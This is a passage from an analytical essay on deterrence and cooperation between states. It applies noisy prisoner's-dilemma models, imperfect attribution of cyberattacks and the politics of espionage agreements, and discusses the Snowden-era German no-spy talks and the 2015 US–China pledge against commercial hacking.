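One remedy is generous tit for tat, which lets some breaches pass, for instance one in three. After A's mistake, B retaliates with a probability of 2/3, A answers that reprisal with a probability of 2/3, and so on, so a mistake leads to only two reprisals on average. If one move in 100 goes wrong, two states playing this way hold back about 97 per cent of the time and average 2.97 points a round.

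Forgiving a rival that always cheats leaves the victim worse off and the rival better off than strict tit for tat would. The rival gets 5 points in the third of rounds when the victim forgives it and 1 point in the rest, an average of 2.33, while the victim averages 0.67. Under strict tit for tat, both would soon be getting 1 point a round.

A rival can do better by cheating in every other round. To find out how much forgiveness a victim can afford, let g be the chance that it forgives. A breach gains the rival 2 points now and, if the victim retaliates, costs it 3 points in the next round. The threat therefore deters the rival only if

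3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2.

When δ is very close to 1, the victim can forgive up to about one breach in three. At δ = 0.9 it can forgive only about one in four, and at δ = 2/3 it cannot forgive any.

Contrite tit for tat relies on the state that made the mistake to repair it. If A cheats by accident, it accepts B's reprisal in the next round without answering it, and both then hold back again. A still retaliates against breaches it did nothing to provoke, so B cannot exploit A's contrition by cheating. The German who apologised for the Prussian guns tried to do something similar with words.

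Contrition works only if A knows it made a mistake. If A held back but B misread the move, B retaliates in the belief that A deserves it, and A sees the reprisal as unprovoked. A then retaliates, B takes this for a new breach, and the two start alternating reprisals after all.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these remedies through tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit for tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. A third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, was not robust.

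### How people handle errors in the laboratory

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that people also cooperated less with a partner who played tit for tat, a strict form of reciprocity, when noise made some moves go wrong.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran a larger experiment in which 384 people at Harvard chose their own strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main version, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players saw the other person's actual move but not the intended one. When a player cooperated, the other player gained 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what the cooperator gave up.

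The table shows how often people held back in their last four games, and how many points per game some strategies would have earned against the mix of strategies people used.

| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choices to hold back** | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| **Always cheat** | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| **Permanent punishment** | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
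| **Tit for tat** | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| **Tit for two tats** | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

With the smallest benefit, restraint could not be an equilibrium, and the strategy of always cheating earned the most. With the two larger benefits, permanent punishment did much worse than tit for tat because an accidental breach soon triggered it.

Most people sensibly became more forgiving when moves could go wrong by accident. With the largest benefit, they overlooked a partner's first breach in 42 per cent of cases when there were no errors and in 77 per cent when one move in 16 went wrong. Many said afterwards that they had taken the first breach for an accident. Cooperation was 82 per cent at this error rate, about as high as without errors, but fell to 59 per cent when one move in eight went wrong.

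Lenient players can be exploited, as tit for two tats was in Axelrod's second tournament. When the benefit from cooperation was largest, the most profitable way to exploit them would have been to cheat in the first round and then play tit for two tats. But this would have earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best cooperative strategy in use, and Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone did it. Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the study in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

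An intelligence service may look harder for such openings than students playing for about $22. Governments also have to guess how many breaches to excuse, while the students could judge this because they saw every move and knew how often moves went wrong.

### Breaches that nobody notices

If a breach is hidden, the victim does not know there is anything to punish or forgive. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year. The Iranians suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). European security researchers eventually found the worm.

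Suppose B catches each breach with probability q and then punishes A permanently. By cheating once, A gains T − R, or 2 points. If B catches it, A gets P instead of R in every later round, and that loss is worth

(R − P)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

today. A will hold back if this loss, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is at least as large as the gain:

qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

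Rearranging gives

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

At δ = 0.9, A loses 18 points if it is caught, so B needs to catch only one breach in nine. The same condition deters a state that plans to cheat repeatedly, because it faces the same choice again after every breach that B misses.

This low figure is encouraging, but it depends on permanent punishment. If B plays tit for tat, A loses only 3 points in the next round if caught, worth 2.7 today, so B has to catch about 74 per cent of breaches to deter A. A state that rarely notices cheating therefore has to threaten severe punishment, which noise makes dangerous.

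### Breaches that come to light late

Now suppose that B always discovers cheating, but only after L rounds. A can cheat throughout those rounds and collect 5 points in each before permanent punishment begins. Its payoff is then worth

[T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ]/(1 − δ),

which must not exceed the R/(1 − δ) that it gets from steady restraint. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T − δᴸ(T − P) ≤ R, so

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

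With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. The left-hand side is the weight that A gives today to the round in which its punishment starts. So a delay is tolerable as long as A gives that round at least half the weight of the present one.

At δ = 0.9, six rounds of delay give 0.9⁶ = 0.53 and seven give 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the longest tolerable delay is six rounds. Cheating is worth 28.7 points with a six-round delay and 30.9 with a seven-round delay, compared with 30 for holding back. The table gives both limits for several values of δ, assuming permanent punishment.

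| δ | Share of breaches B must catch if it finds them at once | Longest tolerable delay if it finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 round |
| 0.6 | 67% | 1 round |
| 0.75 | 33% | 2 rounds |
| 0.9 | 11% | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13 rounds |

At δ = 0.9, restraint can hold even if B catches only one breach in nine, which lets a persistent cheat last nine rounds on average, yet a certain delay of seven rounds is already too long. Random detection deters more because it may catch the cheat in the first round, when the loss weighs most. A state that knows how long its rival needs to discover a breach can plan around the delay, so uncertainty about that period helps the victim.

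How long a round lasts in practice depends on the contest. If a government's δ is 0.9 per year, it can be deterred even if its cheating is discovered six years later. If the rivalry moves so fast that the government's δ is 0.9 per month, the cheating has to be discovered within six months.

### Punishing bad luck

Sometimes a victim sees that something has gone wrong but cannot tell whether anyone cheated. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984 for companies that tacitly agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that a rival is selling too much, or that customers are buying less.

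If the companies ignore low prices, each can safely cheat. Green and Porter showed that they can deter cheating by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a set level, then returning to restraint after a fixed time. Since the threat stops all of them from cheating, every price war follows a fall in demand. The companies know this, but if they stopped fighting price wars, cheating would become profitable again.

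The same reasoning works with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both states can see an alarm that goes off in 70 per cent of rounds in which one of them cheats and 10 per cent of rounds in which neither does. After an alarm, both cheat for a fixed number of rounds and then hold back again. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of punishment are too few to deter cheating, but three are enough.

With three rounds of punishment, the states cheat only during a punishment, but a false alarm still occurs after ten rounds of restraint on average. They therefore spend 3 rounds in every 13 punishing each other for cheating that didn't happen, and average about 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

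The states could wait for two alarms in a row before retaliating. Two successive false alarms are much rarer, at 1 per cent, but a cheat would then get away with one breach. Better detection reduces what a state loses by showing restraint, but as long as false alarms occur, a state that always excuses alarms as false gives its rival a reason to cheat.

### Accusing the wrong state

A victim may also be certain of a breach but not know whom to punish. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) imagine that someone steals the plans for a new fighter jet from an American contractor's computers. The evidence seems to point to China, but other thieves could easily have planted it.

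Suppose three suspects, X, Y and Z, are equally likely to be guilty of a breach. The victim has a test that points to a suspect 80 per cent of the time if that suspect is guilty and 20 per cent of the time if it is innocent. Out of 300 breaches, X commits 100, and the test points to X in 80 of them. Y and Z commit the other 200, and the test wrongly points to X in 40 of those. So when the test points to X, X is guilty in 80 cases out of 120, or two-thirds of the time.

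Odds of two to one that X is guilty are barely enough to act on. A victim that retaliates by no longer holding back raises its payoff from 0 to 1 point a round if X is guilty and will keep cheating, but lowers it from 3 to 1 if X is innocent and would have kept to the limit. At these odds, the average gain (2/3 × 1) equals the average loss (1/3 × 2), so the victim gains nothing on average by retaliating. It may still want to retaliate to deter others, but that risks ending restraint with an innocent state.

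Now suppose that X becomes more aggressive and commits 180 of the 300 breaches, while Y and Z commit 60 each. The test correctly points to Y in 48 of Y's 60 breaches and wrongly points to Y in 48 of the other 240. When it points to Y, it is now right only half the time, although the test is as good as before. The victim does better not to retaliate, so Y can cheat more safely because X cheats more.

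### Hiding behind a worse offender

This effect is the central result of Baliga and colleagues' paper on imperfect attribution. In their model, one of several potential attackers may randomly get an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender may detect an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. It gains by retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who attacked.

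If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect, so they attack more often too. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how the attackers compare with each other. If all of them attacked twice as often, each would look at least as guilty as before. But a government that watches only its worst enemies encourages everyone else to attack, and those attacks make the worst enemies less suspect.

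An attacker can also create the confusion deliberately. In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. American authorities say the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, carried it out and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a plausible culprit, since the United States had already blamed it for hacking Sony Pictures.

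This false flag did not work for long. American officials were privately blaming Russia within weeks, and in 2020 the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. Russia denied involvement, and no court has tested the evidence against the officers. The operation fits the model's prediction that attackers will imitate aggressive states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal pointing to such a state is especially convincing.

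### When better evidence makes things worse

Better attribution usually helps a defender, but the model has exceptions. In one example, the defender sees an alarm in three quarters of rounds with an attack and one quarter of rounds without. After an alarm, it will retaliate only if the alarm is at least as likely to be real as false. The attacker strikes in a quarter of rounds, just often enough to keep the defender undecided.

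The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks. It can retaliate with certainty in those cases. But an alarm without the code now looks more like a false one, so the defender retaliates less often after it. The attacker responds by striking a third of the time, which is more often than before, even though the defender has strictly better information.

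Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender cannot tell who carried them out. In another invented example, Iran gets better at noticing Israeli attacks, but many of the newly noticed ones look Saudi. Iran needs to be more than 75 per cent sure before it retaliates. A signal that had proved Saudi guilt now leaves Iran only 50 per cent sure, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. The extra Saudi attacks also make Iran less sure of the signals that point to Israel, and it ends up retaliating against neither.

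In the model, some improvements never weaken deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or helping the defender detect more attacks that it can trace to the attacker. These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its detection secretly cannot be worse off, but the secret improvement doesn't deter attackers.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate after certain signals. It should then retaliate more readily after clear evidence than it would otherwise choose to, but sometimes less readily after ambiguous evidence.

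In the model, adding a harsher punishment always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender will be tempted to use the milder one whenever it is unsure. Linked retaliation could have the same problem, since a government that can always impose light sanctions may never do more. However, the model leaves out the risk that a harsh response will lead to a wider conflict, which is often why governments choose mild ones.

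### When it pays to blame someone

Even a victim that knows the culprit may prefer to keep quiet. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017), which Axelrod co-wrote, uses this case to introduce the "blame game".

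In this game, an attacker may or may not be vulnerable, meaning that blame can hurt it. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g. Blaming one that is not vulnerable costs the victim C, for instance because it looks weak when it cannot follow up the accusation. Staying silent costs it n, perhaps because the public demands a response. If v is the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, blame is worth vg − (1 − v)C and silence is worth −n. Blaming therefore pays when

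v > (C − n)/(g + C).

Suppose g is 2, C is 4 and n is 1. The victim should accuse the attacker if it thinks the attacker is more than 50 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold drops to about 17 per cent, so a government under pressure at home may accuse a state that it probably cannot hurt.

An attacker that isn't vulnerable to blame attacks regardless of what the victim knows, so better attribution does not deter it. A vulnerable attacker holds back if it expects to be blamed and would lose more from the blame than it gains from the attack. Peace between two states that can attack each other therefore requires both to be vulnerable. Edwards and colleagues add that a state much worse than its rival at attribution may attack first, because it expects to be attacked anyway. Improving attribution on both sides can therefore make peace more stable.

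The model is better for organising questions than for predicting what states will do. Nobody can measure g, C or n directly, and an analyst who already knows that Syria stayed silent can always conclude that speaking up would have left it worse off.

A third party can also set two states against each other if the victim is confident enough to blame the wrong one. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from American military computers. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first suspected Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

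## Why do states avoid treaties on espionage?

Governments could reduce the risk of misjudging each other by agreeing in writing on what counts as a breach and letting each other check. They have done this for some weapons, but never for spying in general. The Hague Regulations of 1907 entitle a spy captured in wartime to a trial, but no general treaty permits or bans espionage in peacetime. Almost every state spies on others and punishes the spies it catches.

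*The Riddle of the Sands* (Terry, 2020) defines peacetime espionage as a state's gathering of non-public information that another state wants to keep secret. A government that secretly copied the weights of a rival country's best AI model would usually fit this definition.

### Lawful, unlawful or neither

Lawyers who think peacetime espionage is lawful rely on the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court held that states are free to do whatever international law does not prohibit. They argue that states may spy because they have never agreed on a rule against it. Some add that spying helps keep the peace because it lets governments see a crisis coming.

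Other lawyers think espionage is unlawful because a state that sends spies abroad exercises its power on another state's territory without permission. Weeks after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960, US Secretary of State Christian Herter told senators that "all forms of espionage" violated sovereignty.

A third group holds that international law neither permits nor forbids espionage. Germany's Constitutional Court took this view when it considered whether the reunified country could prosecute East German spies. It called espionage "legally ambivalent" because international law did not prohibit spying but let the target state punish spies.

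In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to the law on cyber operations, a group of experts agreed that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such. But most of them thought that an otherwise illegal operation is still illegal when its purpose is espionage, according to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*. A minority thought that espionage did excuse some operations.

Terry also judges each operation by its methods, and concludes that most spying is unlawful. He notes that a customary right arises only if states act in a certain way and also claim that the law allows it. States accused of spying deny it or stay silent, and he finds no case of a state defending its spying as legal. This is a good argument against a right to spy, but weaker evidence of a ban, because the states that complain about spying generally do it too. Lubin proposes a more limited "liberty right", which lets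 a state spy but does not oblige anyone else to tolerate it.

Lubin's version fits what governments do. In 2001 the United States expelled 50 Russian diplomats after arresting Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Russia, but neither country stopped spying on the other. Governments could write clearer rules if they wanted them, so the unsettled law does not explain the lack of a treaty.

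### Admitting to the practice

A treaty has to describe what it restricts, which is awkward for governments that deny their own operations, but they can use general terms. In the arms agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". The term included spy satellites, though the United States did not publicly acknowledge that it took photographs from satellites until 1978. Governments can also promise not to do something without admitting to having done it, as the United States and China did in 2015 when they promised not to steal commercial secrets.

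Governments find it harder to admit the details of their spying than to admit that they spy. A state that offered to leave certain computers alone might reveal which ones it could enter, and if it asked its rival to spare certain computers, it would reveal which ones it most wanted to protect.

A simpler explanation is that states good at spying do not want to give it up. Terry quotes the lawyer Matthew Waxman, who wrote in 2011 that the United States was especially strong at extracting information from other countries' systems. American planners might therefore resist limits that would also apply to them. If two rivals each think they gain more from spying than they lose by being spied on, they are in Deadlock, and no form of agreement will help.

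When one state is much stronger than the other, it may prefer an informal arrangement to a treaty that gives both sides the same rights. Koremenos (2014) cites the legal scholar Jacob Katz Cogan, who argues that informal agreements can reflect differences in power that governments cannot formally acknowledge. She adds that researchers have done little to test such explanations systematically.

### Checking without exposing secrets

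Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring. In their model, State B is tempted to arm in secret and State A tries to find out whether it has. Monitoring must give A a good enough chance of catching B cheating without revealing so much about B's defences that A would rather exploit the knowledge than keep to the deal.

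In a "closed" deal, B admits no inspectors and A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]D ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given round, and q is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. D is the total value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off B would be if it were newly armed than if it were punished, and k is what the effort costs. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by catching B in time or by discovering that B is already armed.

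Suppose δ is 0.9, D is 3 and k is 0.1. The table shows how good A's detection has to be.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a round (λ) | B's gain from being armed (G) | Detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 5 | 23 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 6 | 38 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 59 per cent |

The quicker or more valuable the cheating, the better the monitoring has to be. If a state's own intelligence is not good enough to monitor its rival, the rival can make an "open" deal and let inspectors in, but they may see more than the rival can safely show them.

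In the 1920s and 1930s, naval powers signed treaties limiting their fleets. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers were enough to police the limits. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft or armies, partly because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how few weapons it had. The head of its navy ministry worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany.

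In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

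Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that a ban on spying, which they do not discuss, would be even harder to verify. An intelligence agency could prove that it had stopped only by revealing its lists of targets, hacking tools and agents' reports, which are what it most needs to hide. Arms negotiators have sometimes solved such problems. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. It is hard to imagine a similar device for verifying a ban on spying.

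A general ban on espionage would also remove the means by which states check that others are keeping their agreements, including the ban itself. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles, signed in 1972, became possible only when spy satellites let each side count the other's missile silos.

These objections are much weaker against a narrow limit on espionage. Two states that agreed not to steal one kind of secret could still use the rest of their spying to watch each other. The victim of a theft might also find evidence of it on its own computers, without inspecting anyone else's.

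### Speed, ratification and easy exit

Lipson writes that informal agreements and oral bargains "suffuse international affairs". Some of the advantages he lists for them, such as avoiding ratification, are smaller than they look. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents make many binding international agreements without that consent. The difficulty of ratification can therefore explain why a government avoids a treaty, but not why it avoids putting an agreement in writing.

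The United States had to give six months' notice and defend its decision when it left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, whereas a state can abandon an unspoken limit without telling anyone. This freedom is useful when technology changes quickly, as it does in surveillance, because a treaty written about telephone taps may soon be out of date. It also makes the limit less reliable, since the other side has the same freedom.

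### Keeping a quarrel private

The political scientist Carson, who described American silence about Soviet pilots in Korea as tacit collusion, extends the argument to other conflicts in *Secret Wars* (2018). He finds that other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention but often keep quiet about it. His other main cases, according to the Hudson Institute, are the Spanish Civil War, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

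Secrecy spares leaders pressure at home. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that it can also show the enemy that an intervention is meant to stay small. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms and flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Paul Nitze, then a senior State Department official, later recalled that if the US government had published the facts about the Soviet role, the public would have expected it to act. The government was anxious not to spread the war. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that the secret lasted until the early 1990s, when former pilots gave interviews and Soviet archives opened.

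A public treaty on espionage could create the same kind of pressure, because each spy caught would be evidence of a broken promise. But exposing a spy usually leads to expulsions and protests, whereas American leaders feared that exposing the pilots in Korea could lead to a world war. Governments often choose to publicize spying, as the United States did in 2014 when it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Fear of escalation therefore explains silence during a war better than it explains the lack of a treaty on spying.

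Governments also cannot count on keeping their secrets. A leak of American secrets in 2013 led Germany to seek an agreement on espionage, which states usually avoid.

### The agreement Germany did not get

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. On 12 August, the month before Germany's election, Chancellor Angela Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that the United States had offered a no-spy agreement, according to The Local's *Merkel 'deceived' public on No-Spy treaty* (2015).

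*The Americans Lied to Us* (Leyendecker and Mascolo, 2014) reported talk that August of a broad oral agreement covering mutual espionage, industrial spying and breaches of national law. But the Americans may never have offered one. According to a later newspaper report based on German government documents, described in DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015), Merkel had known since 7 August that the Americans had agreed only to consider the idea.

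In October the news broke that the NSA had tapped Merkel's own phone. President Obama said the United States would not monitor her communications, but he made no such promise about other German officials. By January 2014 the talks had stalled. The United States had refused to stop spying on German politicians, to say when it had started listening to Merkel, or to let German officials see a suspected listening post in its Berlin embassy, according to press reports summarised by SecurityWeek.

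These refusals fit several of the reasons states avoid treaties. A halt would have deprived the United States of intelligence it wanted. Giving the date would have meant admitting details of an operation, and a visit to the embassy would have been an inspection. American officials also worried that other countries would ask for whatever Germany got, and there is no obvious reason to grant a limit to one ally but not to others.

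When Merkel visited Washington in May 2014, Obama denied that his government had offered an agreement and then withdrawn it. He said the United States had no "blanket no-spy agreement with any country", including its closest partners, only procedures worked out between intelligence agencies. The inquiry report of the Bundestag, the German parliament, includes his full answer. German officials quoted in Statewatch's *U.S. and Germany Fail to Reach a Deal on Spying* said the effort to reach an agreement had already collapsed.

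Much of this account comes from unnamed officials with reason to blame the other side. But the refusals suggest that the main obstacle was the substance of an agreement rather than its form. The United States did not want to stop spying on Germany, and Germany had little to offer or threaten in return. Rivals would trust each other less than these allies did, but each might be better able to punish the other for refusing.

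### The costs of leaving it unwritten

Unwritten terms tend to be vague. In August 2013 Germany and the United States could not agree on whether there had been an offer of a no-spy agreement. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence and have a reputation for not spying on one another, but Terry notes that it is disputed whether their secret agreements amount to a no-spy agreement.

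Vague terms become more dangerous as the people who discussed them leave office. In February 1990 James Baker, the American secretary of state, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" east. They were discussing Germany, and American officials later denied that he had promised anything about other countries. Russian leaders have long described NATO's expansion into eastern Europe as a broken promise.

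Successors may also not know about a promise. President Kennedy apparently did not tell his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, about the 1962 understanding on the missiles in Turkey. This did no harm because the missiles were gone by April 1963, seven months before Johnson replaced him. A promise with no end date would have depended on someone else telling Johnson.

Outsiders also struggle to judge whether a state is keeping a secret promise. If a year passes without anyone catching a rival's spies, the rival may have kept its promise, failed to get in or escaped notice. A parliament or an ally that does not know the terms cannot tell what would count as a violation. Guzman observes that states make their own commitments less credible when they choose non-binding terms or leave out monitoring.

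### What a written statement could repair

Governments can publish a political statement that has no legal force and needs no ratification. They can write it as a promise about the future without admitting anything about the past. Both sides could then refer to the same text in a dispute, and later governments would have a record of what their predecessors had promised. A new leader could still reject the statement, but other states would be more likely to notice.

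A treaty would also give outsiders a standard for judging a state's spying. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the Soviet Union, made non-binding promises that included respect for human rights. Within a year, Soviet dissidents had formed a group in Moscow to record how their government was breaking those promises.

However, the dissidents could see the abuses they recorded. A public statement about espionage would not make spying any easier to detect, so outsiders still could not tell whether a state was complying or had just not been caught. Other states could also demand the same promise, and voters could demand a response to each breach, which are some of the problems that governments avoid by staying silent.

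Governments may deal with these problems by leaving themselves an exception. In January 2014 Obama publicly promised not to monitor the leaders of close friends and allies "unless there is a compelling national security purpose". The promise was clearer than anything Germany had obtained in private, but only the American government could tell when the exception applied.

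## Have tacit or informal limits worked against cyber espionage?

Some American strategists think written statements are the wrong way to limit hacking. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, argued that rival states can arrive at limits through the operations they run against each other every day. Fischerkeller works at a research institute that advises the Pentagon, and Harknett is a political scientist who has worked at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm. Their argument supported persistent engagement, a strategy the command had set out earlier that year, in which American hackers continually contest their adversaries' operations instead of relying mainly on threats to retaliate.

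### Bargaining through operations

The internet keeps rival states in constant contact, whereas armies usually meet only at borders or in wars. A state can therefore weaken a rival through many small operations, each too minor to start a war. *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) calls the result "agreed competition". The term is adapted from "agreed battle", the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's name for a fight in which both sides accept limits, even if they understand those limits differently and do not mean to keep them permanently.

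Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states have tacitly agreed to avoid cyber operations whose effects would equal those of an armed attack, but have not yet settled what they may do below that limit. Fischerkeller and Harknett deny, for example, that the United States has accepted China's theft of intellectual property. They expect states to settle such questions gradually through repeated encounters.

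Fischerkeller's longer paper, also called *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), bases this on Schelling. One of Schelling's examples was the American bombers that stayed on their own side of certain lines while patrolling during the Cold War. The Soviet Union could presumably recognise the lines and partly monitor them, so the United States could communicate the rule by obeying it. Hackers can't easily do the same, because a hacker who could have entered a network and chose not to leaves no trace, whereas a bomber that turns back may show up on radar.

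Smeets (2019), in *There Are Too Many Red Lines in Cyberspace*, raised a different objection, that very few operations are acceptable to both the United States and its adversaries. The United States wants to stop any operation that weakens its position, but a rational adversary runs only operations that help it, often by weakening the United States. Smeets could think of only one operation acceptable to both, a Chinese attack that flooded the American website GitHub with traffic because two of its users were helping people get around Chinese censorship. The attack served the Chinese government at home and did the United States no lasting harm.

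American attitudes had also hardened. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken almost 22 million records from its Office of Personnel Management, which holds files on government employees. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said "you have to salute the Chinese for what they did", and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Smeets thought that by 2019 Cyber Command would have put such a theft at the top of its list of unacceptable operations.

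Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'*, replied that a state can resist an operation without regarding it as a breach of the rules. They thought states had tacitly ruled out little except armed attack. They did accept that a state that kept winning should restrain itself, because it might otherwise drive the loser to war. This answers Smeets, but it means the agreement covers very little. If states have agreed only to avoid armed attack, stealing an AI model would be an ordinary move in the competition.

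### A bargain or a habit?

The upper limit has held fairly well. According to Lawfare, states have not crossed the threshold of causing physical harm, injury or death. Crossing it is one of seven "red flags" for irresponsible operations that the European think tank interface has proposed because it found existing norms unclear and poorly enforced. There has also not been another disaster like NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and disabled companies around the world. States have been bold below that limit. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis.

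States may be avoiding the worst attacks for reasons of their own. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, so Russia had reason to avoid a repeat whatever other states did. Fischerkeller and Harknett point out that North Korea steals money but does not tamper with the integrity of currencies, which could undermine the world's financial system. They see this as a tacit understanding with the United States, but North Korea also has little reason to destroy the value of the money it steals. A Cato Institute paper argued that cyber operations had not been very effective at achieving decisive results. If a state would gain little from a stronger attack, it has reason to hold back even without a bargain.

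A bargain would leave different evidence. A state that is bargaining passes up operations it could carry out and profit from. It relaxes its restraint when its rival breaks the limit and restores it when the rival complies again. It probably also shows more restraint toward rivals that can retaliate in kind than toward those that can't. A state acting from habit might pass up a profitable operation without thinking about it, but it wouldn't do the rest. Records of officials discussing how the other side would respond would be even better evidence of a bargain.

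If the American agencies are right about the utilities, China has passed up attacks it could have carried out. But fear of war explains this restraint just as well as a bargain over hacking does. As long as neither side breaks the upper limit, no one can observe how a breach would change the other's behaviour.

### The promise of September 2015

The closest test of a limit on theft began with American threats against China. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers, the first foreign government personnel it had accused of hacking for commercial secrets. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations that stole trade secrets by hacking, and later that year newspapers reported that his government was preparing to use them against China. On 16 September Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the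 Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Nine days later, Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced a commitment at the White House. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" if the intent was to give companies or industries a competitive edge. The promise expressly covered trade secrets and other business information that companies keep confidential.

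The wording left several gaps. "Knowingly" gave a government an excuse for theft it had not ordered, and "cyber-enabled" left out theft by bribing an employee. The reference to intent left both governments free to spy for national security. A separate item in the list covered trade secrets taken by any method, but it said only that states "should not" take them for commercial advantage. In the English transcript published by The American Presidency Project, Xi himself said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", and he did not mention intent.

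The two governments also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The agreement provided for no inspections or penalties, but Obama told reporters that it remained to be seen whether actions would follow and said he would use sanctions if he had to.

This commitment was informal but not tacit, since both presidents stated it aloud and both governments published it. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) note in *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* that the White House released the details soon after the visit. The commitment's record is therefore evidence of what a public political promise can do, but we can learn little from it about tacit limits.

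The promise was also less reciprocal than it looked. Obama said at the same news conference that the United States did not hack for commercial gain. If that was true, the United States gave up nothing by making the promise, and China did not have to fear American thefts in return if it broke its word. China did have to fear linked retaliation, in the form of sanctions.

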